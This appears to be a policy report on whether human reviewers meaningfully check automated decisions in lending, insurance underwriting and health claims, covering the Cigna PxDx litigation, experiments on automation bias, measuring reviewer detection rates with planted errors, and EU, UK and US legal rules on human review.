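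Time pressure can also undermine reviewers who do open the files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who reviewed requests that nurses had prepared. Day found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. The request would almost certainly have been denied if Day had not corrected it. Cigna tracked its doctors' time by the minute, and Day said managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. People rather than a model made the mistakes in these files, but an employer that measures only speed also discourages reviewers from checking a model's output.

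The litigation has not yet established what happened. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna used PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". They argue in part that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that at the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court in eastern California dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them and let other parts of the suit go ahead. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he considered whether the allegations were legally sufficient and did not weigh evidence. Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, mistakenly calls the ruling a partial summary judgment.

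A third plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties told the court that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, the request to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. Separate from these suits, state laws govern who may deny a health claim.

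Reviews that exist mainly on paper also occur in recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, was that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) adds that where employers claimed to have human review, it was often inconsistent or superficial.

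### Whether attentive reviewers catch errors

According to ProPublica, the Cigna doctors didn't look at the cases. The legal tests are harder to apply when reviewers do look and have the right information and full authority.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest relevant experiment in 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the lending half, each applicant received a small sum, invested it in a project that tripled it, and chose how much to send back to the lender. For the hiring half, they added up numbers for five minutes.

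The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. Those with a model saw its grade for each characteristic, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. They therefore had the relevant data, an explanation, a warning, complete authority and a reason to care, which is most of what the ICO's criteria require.

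Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic, discriminatory model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

Yet even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and on average they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a model's advice), not automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports only that overseers followed fair and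 unfair advice equally. The fuller result is more troubling because it means reviewers can reject a model's advice very often and still pass on its discrimination.

The experiment has limits because its tasks, sending back part of a gift and choosing between two strangers, differ from repaying a mortgage and underwriting. The researchers also measured discrimination across many choices, so they could not tell how many individual errors a reviewer caught. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals gave some clues about what happens at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they complained that they seldom learned whether their past decisions had been right.

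Other recent experiments found stronger deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences. Without AI, or with an unbiased model, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased model, they favoured the same group as the model up to 90% of the time. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* loosely describes this increase as a 13% drop in bias.

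*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) is closer to lending. Participants used eleven facts about an applicant, including income and credit history, to judge whether the applicant was creditworthy. They decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could see when they changed their minds. Participants relied too heavily on the AI whether its explanations came through a dashboard or a chat assistant, and a more fluent assistant built on a language model made this worse. A good explanation can apparently make reviewers more willing to accept a wrong answer. However, the participants were laypeople, and very few published experiments have studied practising loan officers, claims handlers or fraud analysts.

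The results vary too much for a firm to assume that its reviewers lean one way. Earlier laboratory studies, now mainly of historical interest, found smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another 2019 experiment, people with advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

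Part of the difficulty is checking every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of specialists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. That is a sensible way to find errors, but it conflicts with the ICO's requirement of a real review in every case. A firm that wants its reviewers to find errors and also review every case has to give them much more time.

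### Does discretion help or only reassure?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued, from evidence of this kind, that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In Green's view, an oversight rule does harm because it makes a flawed system look safe, and so easier to adopt, and because it shifts the blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the employee who signed. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it goes ahead.

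Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to a lender that answers every complaint with "a person reviewed your application". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) also objects that the debate concentrates on the person operating the system, when it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and affect it. Even an attentive underwriter is little help to an applicant who has no way to mention the parental leave.

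Some evidence, however, suggests that human adjustments can improve results. In a field experiment published in 2020, Costello, Down and Mehta let a randomly chosen group of commercial lenders adjust a machine-generated credit assessment, while a control group could not. The lenders who could adjust it later had better-performing credit portfolios. The study is several years old and concerned credit between businesses, where a lender may know things about a customer that are not in any database. But unlike the laboratory experiments, it measured real outcomes for working lenders.

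Research on bail and sentencing helps reconcile the two positions. Judges often override algorithms; in one study described in *Man and machine*, they followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that about 10% of the judges they studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90% did worse. When researchers gave a model extra information about the cases, it became better at predicting the more successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting everyone else's, which suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked.

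So discretion can improve decisions, but mostly when the reviewer knows something relevant that the model does not. Green is right that a firm can't assume this. But the evidence doesn't support removing reviewers everywhere, because some of them catch what the model misses. A firm has to check whether its own reviewers improve decisions.

### Why an override rate proves neither care nor neglect

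The override rate combines three separate things: how often the model is wrong, how often reviewers correct it when it is wrong, and how often they change an output that was right. Written as a formula,

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake. Four invented teams, each reviewing 1,000 outputs, show how misleading the total can be.

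| Team | Wrong outputs (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Correct outputs changed (*f*) | Override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 180 |
| C | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 116 |

Teams A and B both override 2% of outputs, but Team A has a good model and catches every mistake, while Team B has a poor model and misses almost all of them. Team D would satisfy a manager who set a 10% override target to prove that reviewers were paying attention, even though its reviewers increase the number of errors from 20 to 116. The Joint Research Centre's professionals looked rather like Team D, since they constantly departed from the model without removing its bias.

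Even a rate of zero could come from reviewers who never open a file or from a model that made no mistakes that month. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the firm can't draw a conclusion from the rate alone.

### Inserting known errors

A firm can measure the detection rate by putting errors into the queue on purpose and counting how many the reviewers correct. Airports have long done this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A firm can also wait for complaints and audits to reveal wrong outputs, but these are slow and incomplete.

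A lender could test its reviewers with closed applications in which the documents clearly support approval, attaching to each a refusal based on a plausible error. For example, the software might have read a monthly income of £3,200 as £2,300, or the model might have treated parental leave as unemployment. The lender disguises the applicants' identities and mixes the cases into the ordinary queue. Its system must block any letter or credit-file entry that a test case would trigger. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. An insurer could do the same with a draft denial for a treatment that the policy covers, and a bank with a copy of a past money-laundering case that carries a falsely low risk score.

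The lender also needs closed applications with correct outputs, including correct refusals. Otherwise, a reviewer who overturns every refusal would appear to have a perfect detection rate. The lender uses these control cases to calculate *f* in the formula.

Suppose the lender inserts 60 wrong refusals over three months and its underwriters correct 42. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 80%. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a nominal one, but individual underwriters can't be ranked this way because each sees too few of the errors. An underwriter who saw 15 and caught ten could have a true rate from about 42% to 85%.

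The result depends heavily on which errors the lender plants. A misread income is easy to find if the payslip is in the file, and reviewers who catch every such error may still miss subtler ones. The lender should draw its test errors from those that complaints and audits have uncovered, and report the detection rate for each type separately. It should exclude errors that leave no trace in the file, since no reviewer could find them.

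How often errors appear also affects how well people catch them. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking carefully. If a lender's model is wrong in 1% of cases and planted errors raise that to 10%, the underwriters will probably become more alert, and the test will overstate how well they normally do. Spreading a small number of planted errors over a longer period reduces this problem, but the test takes longer.

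Reviewers with a low detection rate may be short of time rather than careless. To find out, the lender can repeat the test, giving a randomly chosen half of them twice as long for each file. If that half catches 70% of the errors and the other half catches 45%, the problem is lack of time, and more training in automation bias is unlikely to fix it. If the extra time makes no difference, the lender should look at what the underwriters can see on the screen, whether they understand the model, and what happens to them when they disagree with it.

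## When review is required in lending and insurance underwriting

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to approve every loan refusal or insurance premium before it takes effect. Most of the rules entitle customers to a review on request or require firms to oversee the system as a whole. But a law that forbids a decision without human involvement indirectly requires the firm to involve a person before the decision takes effect.

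| What the rule demands | Rule | Decisions that trigger it | Who may review | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off, in effect | EU GDPR, Article 22, when no exception applies | Significant decisions that would otherwise rest solely on automated processing | A person who does more than follow the model | In force |
| Sign-off, in effect | UK GDPR, Article 22B | The same, when they use health or other special category data and meet neither of two conditions | A person with meaningful involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
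| Review on request | EU GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception | Someone acting for the firm | In force |
| Review on request | EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Someone acting for the lender | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| Review on request | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Someone acting for the firm | In force since 5 February 2026 |
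| Review on request | Colorado's law on automated decisions | Adverse decisions that a model materially influenced; most insurers are exempt | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Oversight of the system | EU AI Act | Credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing and risk assessment | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
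| Oversight of the system | EIOPA opinion | Other uses of AI in insurance | Staff in roles the insurer defines | Published in August 2025; interprets existing law |
| Oversight of the system | US state insurance rules | Insurers' use of models and outside data | Managers and boards | In force in many states |
| Oversight of the system | US model risk guidance | Models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Independent experts | Issued in April 2026; not binding |

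### Where the law in effect requires sign-off

An EU lender that lets software refuse applicants will often rely on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires the automation to be necessary for the contract and not merely cheaper. A life insurer that uses health data, a special category under the GDPR, also needs the applicant's explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Without either, an underwriter has to make the decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, the underwriter's signature may not be enough to make the decision a human one if it draws strongly on a score.

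The UK had almost the same rule until 5 February 2026. Its old Article 22, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, listed the same three exceptions. Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it, but only for decisions made since that date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

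Article 22A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. A lender therefore has weaker grounds for claiming meaningful human involvement if its underwriter relies almost entirely on a credit score.

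A lender that uses ordinary financial data no longer needs one of the old exceptions. It can let software refuse applicants, provided it has a lawful basis for using their data and offers the safeguards in Article 22C. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for special category data, with two ways around it:

- The decision rests entirely on personal data that the applicant has explicitly agreed to the firm using. "Entirely" is a strict word. An insurer that has consent for the health questionnaire but adds a credit file without consent appears to fail this condition.
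- The decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and the use of the data also meets the test of substantial public interest. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 includes a public-interest condition for insurance, so this is the more promising route for a life insurer. The insurer still has to show that the contract needs an automated decision.

If neither condition applies, a person must be meaningfully involved before the insurer acts. The same prohibition could affect lenders that analyse bank transactions, because payments to a clinic or a trade union can reveal special category data.

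Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions when a firm relies, even partly, on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis that the 2025 Act created for purposes such as preventing crime. A lender that uses this basis for its fraud checks can't refuse an applicant on the fraud model's output alone.

### Where customers can ask for a person

The GDPR gives customers a right to human intervention when a decision relies on the contract or consent exception. When a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not explicitly require these to include human intervention, although the GDPR's preamble recommends it, so customers have to check the authorising law to see whether they have that right.

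*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives EU borrowers a broader right. It generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, the consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender, which means a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

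Under Article 22, a lender can argue that its underwriter made the decision and the score was only advice. That argument does not remove the right to a review under the directive, because the right applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing. The directive also bans the use of special category data in these assessments, so a consumer lender can't use health data even if an underwriter checks every file.

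Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Directives take effect through national legislation, so borrowers may have to wait longer in countries that pass theirs late.

UK law has no equivalent of the word "involves", and Article 22C applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The firm must tell customers about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply when a life insurer meets one of the conditions in Article 22B. Article 22C sets no qualifications for the person who intervenes.

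The details could change without a new Act. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. The regulations can also add safeguards, but they cannot amend Article 22C.

### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the earlier law's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It entitles customers to receive notices, correct data and ask for human review. The new law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

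An adverse outcome triggers review if a model "materially influenced" it. The model's output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the result, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or terms so much worse than those offered to similar customers that they are likely to restrict access to the service. A borrower could therefore qualify for review whether software refused the loan or an underwriter did so after reading a score.

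Within 30 days of the decision, the lender must describe the decision and the model's part in it, and explain how to ask for a review. The reviewer needs training for the task and authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, such as payslips, and must not default to the model's output. The lender must give the reviewer enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

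That is a demanding definition, but the lender must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not explain. A lender might argue that an hour of an underwriter's time costs more than a $500 loan would earn.

Customers can also ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, but not to change an opinion, prediction or score. For example, an applicant can have a misread income corrected and then ask for reconsideration. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that the exception for data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not apply to this correction right. Colorado's law therefore covers more of a bank's lending than California's regulations do.

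The Colorado law excludes technology for fraud prevention, identity verification, anti-money-laundering controls and sanctions compliance. If a fraud model ends an application before the credit model runs, the customer may have no right to a review. The law also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules, and it largely exempts health insurers covered by federal health privacy law.

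By 1 January, the attorney general must adopt rules to implement the law. The Colorado Department of Law published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that firms need at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or staged dates. The Chamber also wants a narrower presumption about when an output materially influences a decision. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations urged stronger rules.

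The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind future decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 firms will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected.

A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI may affect the timetable too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a court had barred enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's expected request for an injunction. The bar also covers the replacement law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

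### US federal law requires reasons for a refusal

Outside Colorado, applicants who are refused credit in the United States rely mostly on federal credit law, which requires an explanation but not a human reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

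The reasons a lender gives for an adverse decision have to describe what it actually considered. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be an adequate reason if it is true. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not adequate. A lender with a complex model therefore has to find out which factors lowered a particular applicant's score, and the general rankings of factors that many firms use don't show this.

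If the refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice that gives the credit score, the main factors behind it and the name of the credit bureau. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes, and the bureau must investigate. The bureau does not reconsider the loan, so an applicant who has a mistake corrected usually needs to reapply to the lender.

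Colorado lets a lender combine the state notice with the federal one if the combined notice meets both sets of requirements. The lender can then send one notice instead of two, but it still has a duty to offer a human review.

### Oversight of the system as a whole

The AI Act's high-risk list covers most credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not cover motor insurance, home insurance or the detection of financial fraud. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date of the duties for high-risk systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

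Besides appointing human overseers, a lender or insurer will have to assess how a listed system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how the oversight will work. The Act exempts systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring clearly does.

Some older scorecards might still fall outside the Act. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that use long-established methods, and they mention logistic regression, a standard way to estimate a probability from several factors. Lenders have used it to build scorecards for decades. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to such a scorecard whether or not the software counts as AI.

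For the rest of insurance, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has explained how existing law applies. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) is addressed to national supervisors and adds no new legal requirements. The opinion covers AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it applies to a model that prices motor policies but not to one that prices life policies.

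EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each AI system and match the controls to that risk. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, compliance and audit staff check that it follows the law, and actuaries control the systems in their area. Staff need training suited to their role. If no one can fully explain how a complex model reaches its results, EIOPA accepts more human oversight to partly compensate. This is questionable, because a person who doesn't understand an output is poorly placed to correct it.

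EIOPA's opinion does not call for sign-off or create a right to review on request. EIOPA says insurers should give customers a way to seek redress, but existing complaints procedures would normally be enough. Customers who ask should also get a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. In EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), insurers report that they use AI mostly with human oversight. "Human oversight" could mean anything from an underwriter reading each file to a manager receiving a monthly report.

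American insurance regulators have taken a similar approach. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and about half the states had issued it in some form by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, with stronger controls where customers could suffer more harm. Insurers should assess that risk partly by how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer that fully automates a decision should therefore control the system more tightly, but the bulletin does not require a human reviewer.

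Colorado's insurance rules are stricter about outside data, such as credit histories and shopping records. A 2021 statute prohibits unfair discrimination through such data or the models that use it. The state's governance regulation has covered life insurers since November 2023, and the insurance division extended it to private motor and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must document their models, involve the board and answer complaints with enough information for customers to act on. Neither the statute nor the regulation gives a life insurance applicant the human review that a refused borrower can request from January.

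New York's Department of Financial Services issued an insurance circular letter on AI and outside data in July 2024. Under the letter, insurers should test their underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination and be able to explain the results. When they refuse coverage or charge more, they should give specific reasons and identify the source of the data. An insurer can't avoid this by saying a vendor's model is secret. The letter interprets existing law and does not require a person to approve each decision.

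In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model and have enough influence to bring about changes. They might compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but they do not decide individual applications.

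Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and drafts a recommendation. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including these excluded types. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate capital with their own models.

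### An online loan refused by a score

Take the earlier loan applicant whose income fell during parental leave and whom the lender's software refused at a score of 9%.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to this refusal. If the lender relied on the contract exception, she could ask for a person to intervene, explain the parental leave and contest the decision. The new consumer credit rules would give her much the same rights, including a review of the assessment itself, if her country had brought them into force. If an underwriter had read the file and refused her, she might lose her rights under Article 22 but would keep those under the consumer credit rules.

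In the UK, the lender needs no exception for the automated refusal unless it used special category data or relied on recognised legitimate interests. It must still offer the Article 22C safeguards, so the applicant can ask for human intervention and send her employer's letter. If an underwriter had been meaningfully involved in the refusal, the applicant would have no right under these articles to have a second person review it, but she could complain through the lender's ordinary procedure.

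In most of the United States, an applicant who is refused a loan receives the main reasons for the refusal. A reason such as "insufficient income" might be accurate without showing that the lender misunderstood a temporary drop in income. The applicant can ask the lender to reconsider, but federal credit law does not require the lender to have a person do so. In Colorado, from January, the applicant can request a review by someone with authority to approve the loan, as long as the review is commercially reasonable.

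None of these systems would have required anyone to read her payslips before the refusal.

### A life policy priced on health data

Suppose a 45-year-old man applies online for life insurance and reports that he has type 2 diabetes. The insurer's model puts him in a higher risk class, and the software offers cover for £38 a month instead of £25. His doctor could confirm that his blood sugar has been under control for three years, but the form did not ask about this.

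In the UK and the EU, much depends on whether the higher premium affects him significantly. An extra £13 a month is debatable, but a refusal or a price he can't afford would be a much clearer case. If the effect is significant, the UK insurer needs either explicit consent for all the personal data behind the decision, or both a contractual or legal ground and the public-interest condition. Consent must also be freely given, so it is less secure if the insurer offers no other way to apply. If neither route is available, an underwriter must be meaningfully involved before the insurer sets the premium.

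An EU insurer must comply with the GDPR's similar restrictions on health data. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require human oversight of its pricing model. Overseers might notice that the model treats all diabetics alike, but the applicant will not get a personal review. EIOPA's opinion doesn't apply, because life insurance pricing is high-risk under the Act.

In the US, an insurance applicant quoted a higher premium generally has no legal right to a human underwriter. If a consumer report contributed to the higher premium, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a notice. A New York insurer should also give specific reasons. Colorado's new right to review has an exemption for insurance, so the applicant would have a weaker claim to a human reviewer there than someone refused a small loan.

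### Should a person approve every refusal?

The best argument for sign-off is that most people with a good case will never ask for a review. The borrower on parental leave may assume the lender understood her circumstances. If she does ask, she has to read the notice, gather evidence and wait, perhaps while she needs the money. Under sign-off, the lender bears this burden and can correct a mistake before it does harm.

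Lenders also have weak incentives to find wrong refusals. A bad loan appears in their accounts as a loss, but turning away a good borrower does not. Reviewing the file before refusing is one of the few chances to catch the mistake. Costello, Down and Mehta's field experiment with commercial lenders also supports giving lenders discretion.

The first objection to reviewing every refusal is the time it takes. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 250 refusals takes more than 62 hours, while reviewing only the ten that applicants request takes two and a half. Applicants will wait longer, or the lender will shorten each review until it has little value. Small loans may also become unprofitable, and the lender may then stop offering them to the applicants whose refusals it would most often have to review.

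Human underwriters also disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an exercise in which an insurance company's underwriters independently priced the same cases. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while executives had expected about 10%. If an underwriter has to sign off on a decision, the applicant's result could depend on which underwriter reviews it.

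Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, compared machine and human underwriting in a randomised experiment on US car loans. Loans underwritten by machine earned about 10% more profit than those underwritten by people, and their default rates were about 7% lower. This is good evidence against returning the whole decision to underwriters. It is weaker evidence on whether underwriters should check a model's refusals, and profit on approved loans cannot show how many good borrowers either method turned away.

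The choice between reviewing every refusal and reviewing only on request depends on how many mistakes each approach corrects and how many reviews it takes. In the earlier example, two underwriters each reviewed the same 250 refusals, 20 of which were mistakes. One corrected 12 and the other corrected three. Suppose instead that the lender reviews only on request, and that ten people ask, four of whom were wrongly refused. If new evidence from those four lets the reviewer correct three of the mistakes, ten reviews fix as many as the weaker underwriter fixed in 250.

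With the better underwriter, sign-off corrects four times as many mistakes as review on request. A law that requires signatures but doesn't require firms to test their reviewers could produce either result, and there is little evidence on which is more likely in practice. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. An estimate of how many wrong refusals the rules would correct would be just as useful.

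The present approach of review on request therefore seems reasonable for small, standard loans, provided that lenders make it easy to request a review and are willing to accept new evidence. The case for sign-off is stronger for a life policy priced on a complicated medical history, because an underwriter can obtain a doctor's report that wasn't available to the model, and an extra day usually matters less than it does to a loan applicant.

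## When review is required for insurance claims

Most borrowers get a human review only if they ask for one, but in a growing number of US states a health insurer must provide one before it refuses to cover treatment. These states' laws allow software to help approve a request but require a qualified person to decide any denial. Most of the laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment, so they don't cover many of the other reasons insurers give for not paying.

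### The statutes in California and Washington

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), covers reviews that a health plan carries out before, during or after treatment. Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

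The plan's other staff may approve requests, but SB 1120 doesn't explicitly state whether software may approve one by itself. Read literally, one sentence in the law reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician. But that sentence refers back to a provision about denials and modifications, so plans can reasonably conclude that automatic approval is allowed.

The plan normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. If it refuses, it must give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a doctor who thinks nobody read the file can call that person.

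Washington's law is more explicit about approvals. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows algorithms to process and approve requests for prior authorisation, but an insurer may not use them without human review to deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or health professional may issue such a denial, after considering much the same evidence as in California. AI also may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. The law has applied since 11 June 2026, but only to prior authorisation, so it doesn't cover refusals to pay after treatment.

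Washington's prior authorization law lets physicians and other licensed health professionals deny care, although its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, said that "only physicians should have the power" to do so, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

Washington's larger insurers must report each year the percentage of their denials that AI "aided". They must also list the treatments for which appeals most often succeed. The two sets of figures are separate, so the state will learn how common AI-aided denials are but not whether patients overturn them on appeal more often than other denials.

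### What other states require

Four states passed similar laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). More states followed in 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) also includes Minnesota. The table combines these lists with details from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A clinical peer is usually a clinician in the same field as the one who requested the treatment.

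| State and law | Trigger | Reviewer | Records or disclosure | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Denial, delay or modification | Licensed clinician competent in the issue | Written reasons; reviewer's name and number to the provider | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 815 | Denial | A person; software may not decide | Tools open to state inspection | 1 September 2025 |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Denial | Health care provider | Quarterly report on whether AI was used in denials | 1 October 2025 |
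| Nebraska, LB 77 | Denial, delay or modification | None named in the AI provision | AI use disclosed to providers, patients and the public | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, SB 5395 | Denial; AI also can't be the sole means of delay or modification | Licensed clinician | Reviewer's credentials in denials; yearly share of AI-aided denials | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Denial | Health care provider, reviewing independently | None specific to AI | 1 July 2026 |
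| Iowa, HF 2635 | Denial, delay or downgrade | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Written reasons; reviewer's qualifications to the provider | 1 July 2026 |
| Minnesota | Denial | A person | AI use disclosed to patients and the state | 25 August 2026 |
| Alabama, SB 63 | Denial | A person | AI use disclosed; yearly certification | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | Denial | Qualified professional | Report to the state; accuracy audits | 1 January 2027 |
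| Georgia, SB 444 | Denial | Review in which a clinical peer takes part | None specific to AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah, SB 319 | Denial | A person using independent medical judgement | AI use disclosed; approval and denial statistics published | 1 January 2027 |
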